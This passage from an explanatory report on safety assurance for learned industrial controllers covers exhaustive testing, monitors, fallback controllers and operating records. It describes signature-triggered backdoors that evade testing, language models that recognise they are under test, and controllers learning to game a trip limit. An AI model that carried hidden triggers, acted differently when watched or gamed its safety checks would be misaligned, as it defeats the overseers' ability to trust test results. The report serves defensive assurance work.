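| Allowed inputs in total | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Answers the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
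| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Checking is much faster than training. At 46 microseconds per output, one processor could check all 36 million inputs of the second system in under half an hour. Both systems also produce outputs far faster than the once-a-second updates aircraft need.

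The finished system matches the table at every allowed input, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only needs more stored corrections. Engineers therefore don't have to estimate how well the network generalises to new inputs. The two systems also avoid one problem with successive decisions. Each input includes the previous advice, so testing every input covers all the previous advice the system could have given.

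The guarantee has limits. The system relies on rounding for inputs that fall between the allowed ones, whereas the original table blends the values of neighbouring entries. Christensen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier Safety Net that covered continuous ranges, though only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single time to closest approach. A system that agrees with the table also repeats any bad advice in it.

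Grid size is the main obstacle to wider use. The simplified turning system assumes both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. According to Christensen and colleagues, a grid covering the full range of speeds and distances would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 54,000. The other system's grid would grow from 4 million points to about 130 million.

Each additional input multiplies the number of combinations. At 46 microseconds per answer, the 10¹³ combinations for the invented column would take one processor 15 years, or 1,000 processors less than a week. The owner could perhaps afford that, but would have no table of correct valve positions to check the answers against. A model that reads colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers as input, and if each can take 256 values, there are more than 10⁷³⁰⁰ possible pictures. Large models usually take inputs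 at least this complex, so a faster computer would not make it possible to test every input.

A Safety Net suits a small function with a known answer for every input. In a plant, it might suit a network that compresses a large table of safe operating limits, but not one that learned its own way to run the column.

### Hidden triggers

A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's computers, could plant a backdoor, a hidden response that makes the controller misbehave when it receives an input only the attacker knows. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect.

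One way to plant a backdoor works with any machine learning model. It uses a digital signature, which lets software confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered model gives the answer the attacker wants if its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves normally. A tester who can only try inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Modern signatures are designed to make forgery infeasible, so even a billion trials would make no practical difference.

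A second backdoor construction escapes detection even if the inspector has the model's parameters and training data. It applies to particular training methods that use randomly generated features, so it doesn't prove that every backdoor in every network can escape inspection. The attacker can use the training procedure and data the buyer specifies and tamper only with the random numbers. The buyer would therefore also have to control those numbers, for instance by repeating the training with a seed the supplier did not choose.

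These results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the paper's conclusion that detection is impossible applies to classifiers, such as a camera system that looks for flames. The first construction could also be placed around a program that sets valve positions, such as the invented controller, but the attacker would then have to manipulate the controller's readings very precisely. That would be difficult to do by physically disturbing a column, but much easier for someone who could alter the data between the transmitters and the controller.

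A trigger that requires a valid signature would almost never appear by chance in ordinary operation, so a failure rate measured in trials could be accurate and still give no protection. The attacker decides when the trigger appears, and no operational profile covers that. Testing every allowed input and getting correct answers would rule out a trigger among them. For a large model, the practical defences are control over who trains and delivers it, secure data connections, and protection that the same attacker can't disable.

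### Models that recognise a test

A learned model might also behave differently under test even if nobody planted a trigger. Since 2024, developers and outside evaluators of large language models have reported test outputs that included statements that the model was probably being tested. Such a statement weakens the assumption that test results represent normal use, though it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have behaved differently.

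This concern mainly applies to controllers built around language models, which might read alarm logs, maintenance notes and operators' messages. A made-up plant name or an unrealistically tidy log could reveal that the situation is a test. The controller in the invented column example receives only ten measurements, with no description of its situation. It could still respond to a difference between simulated and real readings, such as missing sensor noise, so the earlier comparison between bench tests and plant records is still worth making.

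Testers could feed live plant data to a controller that uses a language model, without letting the controller move the valves. This removes many clues that it is being tested but adds another, since the plant never responds to its commands. Testers should also compare its behaviour before and after it takes control, with the independent trip in place.

### Safety arguments for reinforcement learning

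Each method leaves gaps, so developers often combine evidence from several methods in an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why a system is safe enough. Imrie and colleagues propose AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building such arguments for programs trained by reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for models trained on examples with known answers.

AMLAS-RL has six stages. Developers define the system's safety requirements, translate them into requirements for the learned program, plan the training and testing, train the program, verify it, and test it in the complete system. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. A separate team plans the verification, and the developers don't see that plan while they build the program.

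Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It should spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

| Test | Reached the goal (at least 60% required) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit of 20) | Hit the obstacle (at most 10% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
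| Verification team, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed with random starts but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the planning stage. This result supports the procedure, because the separate team's harder tests found a weakness that the developers' trials had missed.

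The numbers are less convincing as evidence of safety. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% lower confidence bound of about 58%, so even the developers' result doesn't establish the required 60%. The 20-step limit applies to each journey, but the results give averages, and many journeys could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.9. The verification team also used model checking on a simplified model of the vehicle. Two symbols are swapped in the printed formulas, so the first formula requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60% of the time. This is presumably a slip, since the reported results have the outcomes the right way round, but it shows why someone should check the formulas in a safety argument as well as the conclusions.

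Imrie and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and leave tests on a physical robot to future work. The demonstration shows that developers can follow the procedure and that doing so can lead them to go back and fix a problem, but not that controllers developed this way have fewer accidents. Its 10% limit on collisions is also far looser than any target for a chemical plant. For the column, AMLAS-RL would be most useful for organising the evidence so that an assessor could see which requirement each test supports, though the failure rate would still have to come from the tests themselves.

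### A commercial scheme for statistical evidence

In October 2026 the certification company TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems. The companies want manufacturers to be able to use the test results when they seek approval for machines with AI in a safety role.

According to the announcement, QuantPi's platform describes a system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits, and needs no access to the model's parameters or training data. Its quality management follows ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. Philipp Adamidis, QuantPi's chief executive, says a notified body responsible for machinery has formally recognised the company's evidence.

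The announcement gives no test results, sample sizes or error rates to support these claims, and it names no product certified with the method. Recognition by a notified body could be valuable to a manufacturer because it suggests that an assessor will consider the results, but it does not mean that the body has accepted any particular controller as safe. Being "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, as the announcement puts it, is also a weaker claim than accreditation by an outside body.

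Testing can plausibly give some guarantee about a controller without looking inside it. The rule of three gives a confidence limit on the failure rate this way, but only with enough independent trials that match real use. Any guarantee also depends on the operating environment, which TÜV SÜD says is difficult to model and test in full for robots and autonomous machines. A platform that sees only inputs and outputs could not find a backdoor protected by a digital signature.

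A manufacturer considering the scheme should ask how many independent trials support the confidence limit, who decided what counted as a failure, where the weights for different operating conditions came from, and whether the result still applies after retraining. If the answers are good, the scheme could save a notified body from judging every manufacturer's statistics from scratch.

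## Relying on an independent trip or monitor

Most designs, like the invented column's, certify a simple protective layer and make no safety claim for the learned controller. As Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) explain in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, this is appealing because a simple layer is easier to verify and because testing the two layers separately takes far less time than measuring the accident rate directly.

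It would take 15,000 accident-free plant-years to show from operation alone that the hypothetical column has no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ overpressure accidents a year. Bounding the demand rate and the trip's failure probability separately takes 30 plant-years without a demand, about 12,000 simulated demands for the trip's program, and proof tests for its hardware. If each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, both hold at least 90% of the time, so an assessor who wants 95% confidence in the combined claim needs somewhat longer trials.

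Security advice is similar. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). According to Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal, quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance encourages caution about basing safety decisions on language models because they are unpredictable and hard to explain. This is a vendor's reading, since Fowler's company sells security software.

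### Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD

The separate route depends on the multiplication used earlier to set the trip's target:

accident rate = demand rate × PFDavg.

If the controller caused one demand a year instead of 0.1, the invented trip would have to reach a PFDavg of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. The single-channel trip can't do that. The two-channel version described earlier has a hardware PFDavg of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for program errors. Supporting a claim that program errors stay within that limit takes about 28,000 trials without a failure, or 19 days at one trial a minute.

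NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says the formula is correct only if demands are very short. If the protection has to keep working for some time, it can also fail during the demand:

accident rate = demand rate × (PFDavg + λD),

where λ is the rate at which the protection fails while in use and D is the average length of a demand. In the notes' example, a fire pump fails to start in 2% of fires, breaks down 0.01 times per hour while running, and has to run for three hours. With one fire every 20 years, the simple formula predicts an uncontrolled fire every 1,000 years. Including breakdowns makes it one every 400 years. The column's steam valve has an easier job, since a spring holds it shut.

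Demands must also be rare, which is why IEC 61508 limits its on-demand scale to one a year. If demands come much more often than proof tests, one will almost always occur after a dangerous failure and before a technician finds it. The invented column's trip fails dangerously only once in about 285 years, so accidents can't be more frequent than that if the owner repairs the trip after each accident. With 20 demands a year, however, the formula would predict an accident every 29 years.

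Finally, whatever causes the demand must leave the trip working. This condition is the hardest to check.

### One cause for both failures

Imagine that the column's owner saves money by connecting the trip to the controller's pressure transmitter. If the transmitter freezes at 4 bar while the real pressure rises, the controller has no reason to cut the steam and the trip never acts. Suppose this shared fault disables both layers during a demand 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. The accident rate is then about

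0.1 × 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.0052 per year.

The shared fault affects only one demand in 20, but it increases the accident rate by 25 times the target. An accident now occurs about once every 190 years instead of once every 5,000. A second trip channel would not help if it used the same transmitter.

To limit this contribution to a tenth of the target, the owner would have to show that the shared fault coincides with a demand no more than once in 50,000 years. No plant can show that from its records, so an assessor has to look for shared causes in the design. Clause 9.4 of IEC 61511 requires this assessment. Kenexis explains that it covers the independence, diversity and physical separation of the layers, and any causes of failure they share with the ordinary control system. Separate transmitters may still fail together if the same dirty fluid plugs both connecting tubes, and a single bypass switch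 can disable several devices.

Shared assumptions are harder to find than shared parts. If the controller's makers and the trip's designer both overestimate the condenser's capacity, the controller may let the pressure rise faster than the trip's valve can stop it, even though both layers are working as designed.

A learned monitor can share both training data and sensors with the controller. If it is trained in the same simulator, it may also fail to recognize blocked condensers. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the learned component and predicts how risky the component's output is. Such a monitor could catch a bad response to good readings, but a frozen transmitter might cause both programs to err. Terrosi and colleagues followed the usual advice and gave their monitor a different sensor from the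 controller's.

The layers at Buncefield had separate hardware, but the same organisation looked after both. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) notes that the tank's gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August 2005. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, staff had stopped logging the regular faults. The faulty gauge was therefore placing more demands on a disabled switch, and nobody was counting them.

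### A safer controller with a weaker monitor

Terrosi and colleagues argue that a monitor's success depends on the kinds of danger the controller creates. They therefore call it an illusion that the formula lets an owner retrain the controller freely as long as the new version causes no more demands than the old one.

They tested this with a simulated car. A program trained by reinforcement learning drove it, and a separate monitor without any machine learning could apply the brakes. The researchers saved five versions of the driving program during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the runs with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth:

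| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove more safely on its own, but the car with its monitor crashed more often. Extra training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the fifth version with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Multiplying its crash rate without the monitor by the monitor's old failure rate would have given an estimate of 0.107.

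The cars in the study by Terrosi and colleagues were extremely unsafe, and they say their numbers don't apply to real vehicles. The study shows that the effect can happen but doesn't establish how often. They advise reassessing the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is much more work than testing each alone.

The same thing could happen on the invented column. Suppose the original controller causes 0.1 slow pressure rises a year, which the improved trip stops unless it has failed, and 10⁻⁵ rises a year that are too fast for any trip. Together these cause 1.85 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. If retraining cuts the slow rises to 0.03 a year but increases the fast ones to 3 × 10⁻⁴, demands on the trip fall by 70% but accidents nearly double.

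A controller can also learn to run close to the trip limit. If the training simulator shuts off the steam at 6 bar and the only penalty is lost production, the controller may learn to run at 5.8 bar, where the condenser can handle more vapour. At 0.6 bar per minute, the pressure takes over three minutes to climb from 4 to 6 bar, but only 20 seconds from 5.8. Small disturbances would become demands on the trip, and operators would have almost no time to respond. The makers can discourage this by penalising any pressure above 5 bar in training.

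Using a monitor's alarms in training may create a similar problem, because the controller could learn to avoid the alarm without avoiding the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concerns much more general AI systems, recommends monitoring techniques that differ from those used in training. It says that development can make a monitor less useful, but that the effect will probably be minor. Terrosi and colleagues leave the question open for their car. An owner can answer it for a particular controller by measuring the monitor's success before and after training.

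### Switching to a fallback controller

A trip stops production, so owners prefer a milder response when there is time for one. Runtime assurance provides one by taking control away from the learned controller before the trip has to act. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to test new controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

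The safe controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. On the invented column, it could hold the steam valve at a low setting and return all the condensed liquid to the column. This would stop production but keep the column warm and ready to resume.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Let r be the fastest possible pressure rise, T the time from a dangerous move until the pressure stops rising, and m the measurement error. To keep the pressure below 6 bar, the monitor must switch at or below

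6 − rT − m.

Assume r is 0.6 bar per minute and m is 0.1 bar. The monitor checks every 5 seconds, the valve takes 20 seconds to move, and the hot reboiler keeps making extra vapour for another 40 seconds. T is then 65 seconds, so the monitor must switch at 5.25 bar. If it checked only once a minute, it would have to switch at 4.7 bar, and ordinary fluctuations around 4 bar might trigger it often.

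A fixed limit must always allow for the fastest rise. Reachability analysis instead calculates every state the column could reach from its present state in the next T seconds, and the monitor switches to the fallback if any of them is unsafe. This gives the learned controller more freedom when the column is steady, but the calculation has to finish in time and is only as accurate as the model of the column. The fallback also needs a proof, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) says most methods of constructing a safe controller work poorly on systems with many variables.

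Process plants already use simple versions of this design. Ed Marszal of Kenexis describes furnaces that heat liquid in tubes. If the flow drops, the ordinary control system turns the burner down to a small flame, which protects the tubes and avoids a long restart. Some owners delay the trip to give the small flame time to work, but the delay must fit within the process safety time, which is the time available to bring the process to a safe state. The standard still limits how much credit ordinary controls can receive.

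Switching can itself be risky if it interrupts an action. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends withdrawing a robot's authority at random points in testing and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. The column's testers could do the same during start-ups and feed changes, when a sudden switch is most likely to upset the process.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

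A spring closes the column's steam valve if the power fails, so the safe state needs no other working equipment. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines two-legged robots, which fall over if they lose power while walking and are then a hazard to anyone nearby. Their safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires power, sensors and a working balance program.

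Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot picks up and drops a one-inch cube. When someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends the robot a wireless stop message. Established methods can assess everything up to that message. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, two switches called contactors then cut the power, and the whole chain has a PFH of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. On the humanoid, a balance program replaces the contactors. The program runs on a computer with no safety rating, and nobody has established its failure rate, so the researchers claim no SIL for the complete system.

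The accident-rate formula doesn't hold here, because one fault in the balance program could make the robot lurch towards a person and also prevent a safe stop. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still. A more abrupt stop could topple the robot, so it isn't necessarily safer.

Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, more than the short side of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. The estimate appears to include the ordinary wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With the longer delay, the total is almost 1.3 seconds.

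The team also cut communication in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is still 22%. The team has yet to test stopping distance and false stops.

In some process plants, a chemical reactor that generates its own heat may likewise need cooling pumps to keep running after a shutdown, so its protection has to include the pumps and their power supply.

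### Rules and learned detectors

A rule-based monitor checks conditions that engineers have written down. A learned anomaly detector looks for readings unlike those in its training data, including combinations nobody thought to list. On the invented column, they would compare roughly as follows:

| | Rule-based monitor | Learned anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Switches if the pressure passes 5.25 bar | Switches if the ten readings form an unfamiliar pattern |
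| Likely misses | Dangers that no rule covers | Dangers that resemble normal operation |
| Likely false alarms | Harmless moves that break a strict rule | Harmless but new conditions, such as a different feed |
| Main evidence | Review of the rules, proof and tests | Statistical trials, with the same difficulties as for the controller |

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a rule-based system called FAME on a simulated car. The car used a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Engineers wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turned it into a monitor. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

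The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In 31 of another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31. In one case, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked person had vanished.

Both misses happened because the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang suggest adding one, but their proposed rule depends on whether the object really is a pedestrian. That information is available in simulation, but a monitor on a real car would need another sensor to get it.

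The monitor missed two of 31 such failures, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 19%. That supports only about a fivefold reduction in risk, compared with 500-fold for the column's trip. This figure covers only detection, because the study did not test whether the car could have avoided a collision after each alarm. Yang and Wang give an upper limit of 3.6% for false alarms, so the car could still brake needlessly on as many as one in 28 ordinary runs.

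False alarms matter more for a monitor that runs all year. A learned detector that checked the invented column every minute and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would interrupt the controller about 53 times a year, and operators might well switch it off. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) therefore proposes measuring the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost to its interventions.

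*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a camera-based system that helps aircraft land. A detector of unfamiliar images worked well when the researchers corrupted the pictures. A second kind of monitor, which looks for likely errors by the model itself, added little there, although in an earlier experiment it had removed about as much hazard as the other monitors while reducing performance much less. Used together, the monitors achieved nearly the sum of their separate gains. The column's owner could likewise use a learned detector to warn operators of unfamiliar conditions and reserve automatic switching for a few simple rules.

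Any monitor can fail unnoticed, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003. If the column's monitor stops working once every five years and someone checks it once a year, that failure alone gives it a PFDavg of 0.1. A watchdog helps by treating silence as a fault, as the humanoid does when stop messages can no longer reach it. But a watchdog can't detect a failed monitor that keeps reporting that all is well, so the monitor also needs regular tests with simulated dangerous readings.

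### What to record in operation

A certificate depends on assumptions about the demand rate, the trip and the conditions in the plant, and operating records show whether these still hold. For each demand on the hypothetical column, the log should include the cause, the controller's moves and the steam valve's closing time, as well as the details recommended earlier. It should cover near misses in the same detail because they are more common than demands and give earlier warning. It should also record each bypass's start time, end time, reason and approver.

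Drift is easier to overlook because no single event marks it. The owner should track changes in the gap between the controller's and the trip's pressure readings, the valve's closing time, the column's usual pressure, and how often each tested operating condition occurs. If the usual pressure rises gradually from 4.0 to 4.6 bar, a retrained controller may be running the column closer to the trip limit because that is more profitable.

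*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes three possible responses to a monitor's findings. Engineers can ignore those that don't affect control, take protective action, or use them to improve the design. Some findings should also suspend the certificate. These thresholds are for the invented column:

| Record | Finding that suspends the certificate | Reason |
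|---|---|---|
| Demands | Two in one year | The chance is 0.5% if the true rate is 0.1 a year |
| Trip response | One failure to stop the steam in time | A trip that just meets its target does this on one demand in 500 |
| Near misses | Six above 5 bar in one year, when the simulator predicts 1.5 | The chance is 0.4% if the prediction is right |
| Bypasses | More than two hours a year without other protection | This uses up the margin left by the trip's hardware |
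| Common causes | One event that impairs both layers | The accident-rate formula no longer applies |
| Drift | Regular operation in conditions outside the tests | The trial results don't cover them |
| Changes | A new controller version, feed or trip setting without a joint reassessment | The old evidence may not apply |

The statistical thresholds will sometimes give the wrong result. If the owner checks yearly for 15 years, the limit on demands has about a 7% chance of suspending a sound certificate at some point. That risk seems acceptable, since the alternative is to wait for more demands on a trip that may no longer be good enough. The owner should agree the thresholds with the assessor before operation begins, when nobody has a production target to protect.

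Buncefield would have met several of these conditions. The site went months without a working switch, and IChemE says it also fitted a new type of switch without assessing the change. Maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said otherwise. A disagreement like that should lead to a suspension until someone explains it, even if the switch passed the official test.

The response to a suspension depends on which layer is in doubt. If the evidence for the learned controller no longer holds, the column can keep running under its fallback controller while the trip stays active. If the evidence for the trip no longer holds, the owner needs to provide other protection or shut the column down, because the fallback controller was never certified to replace the trip.
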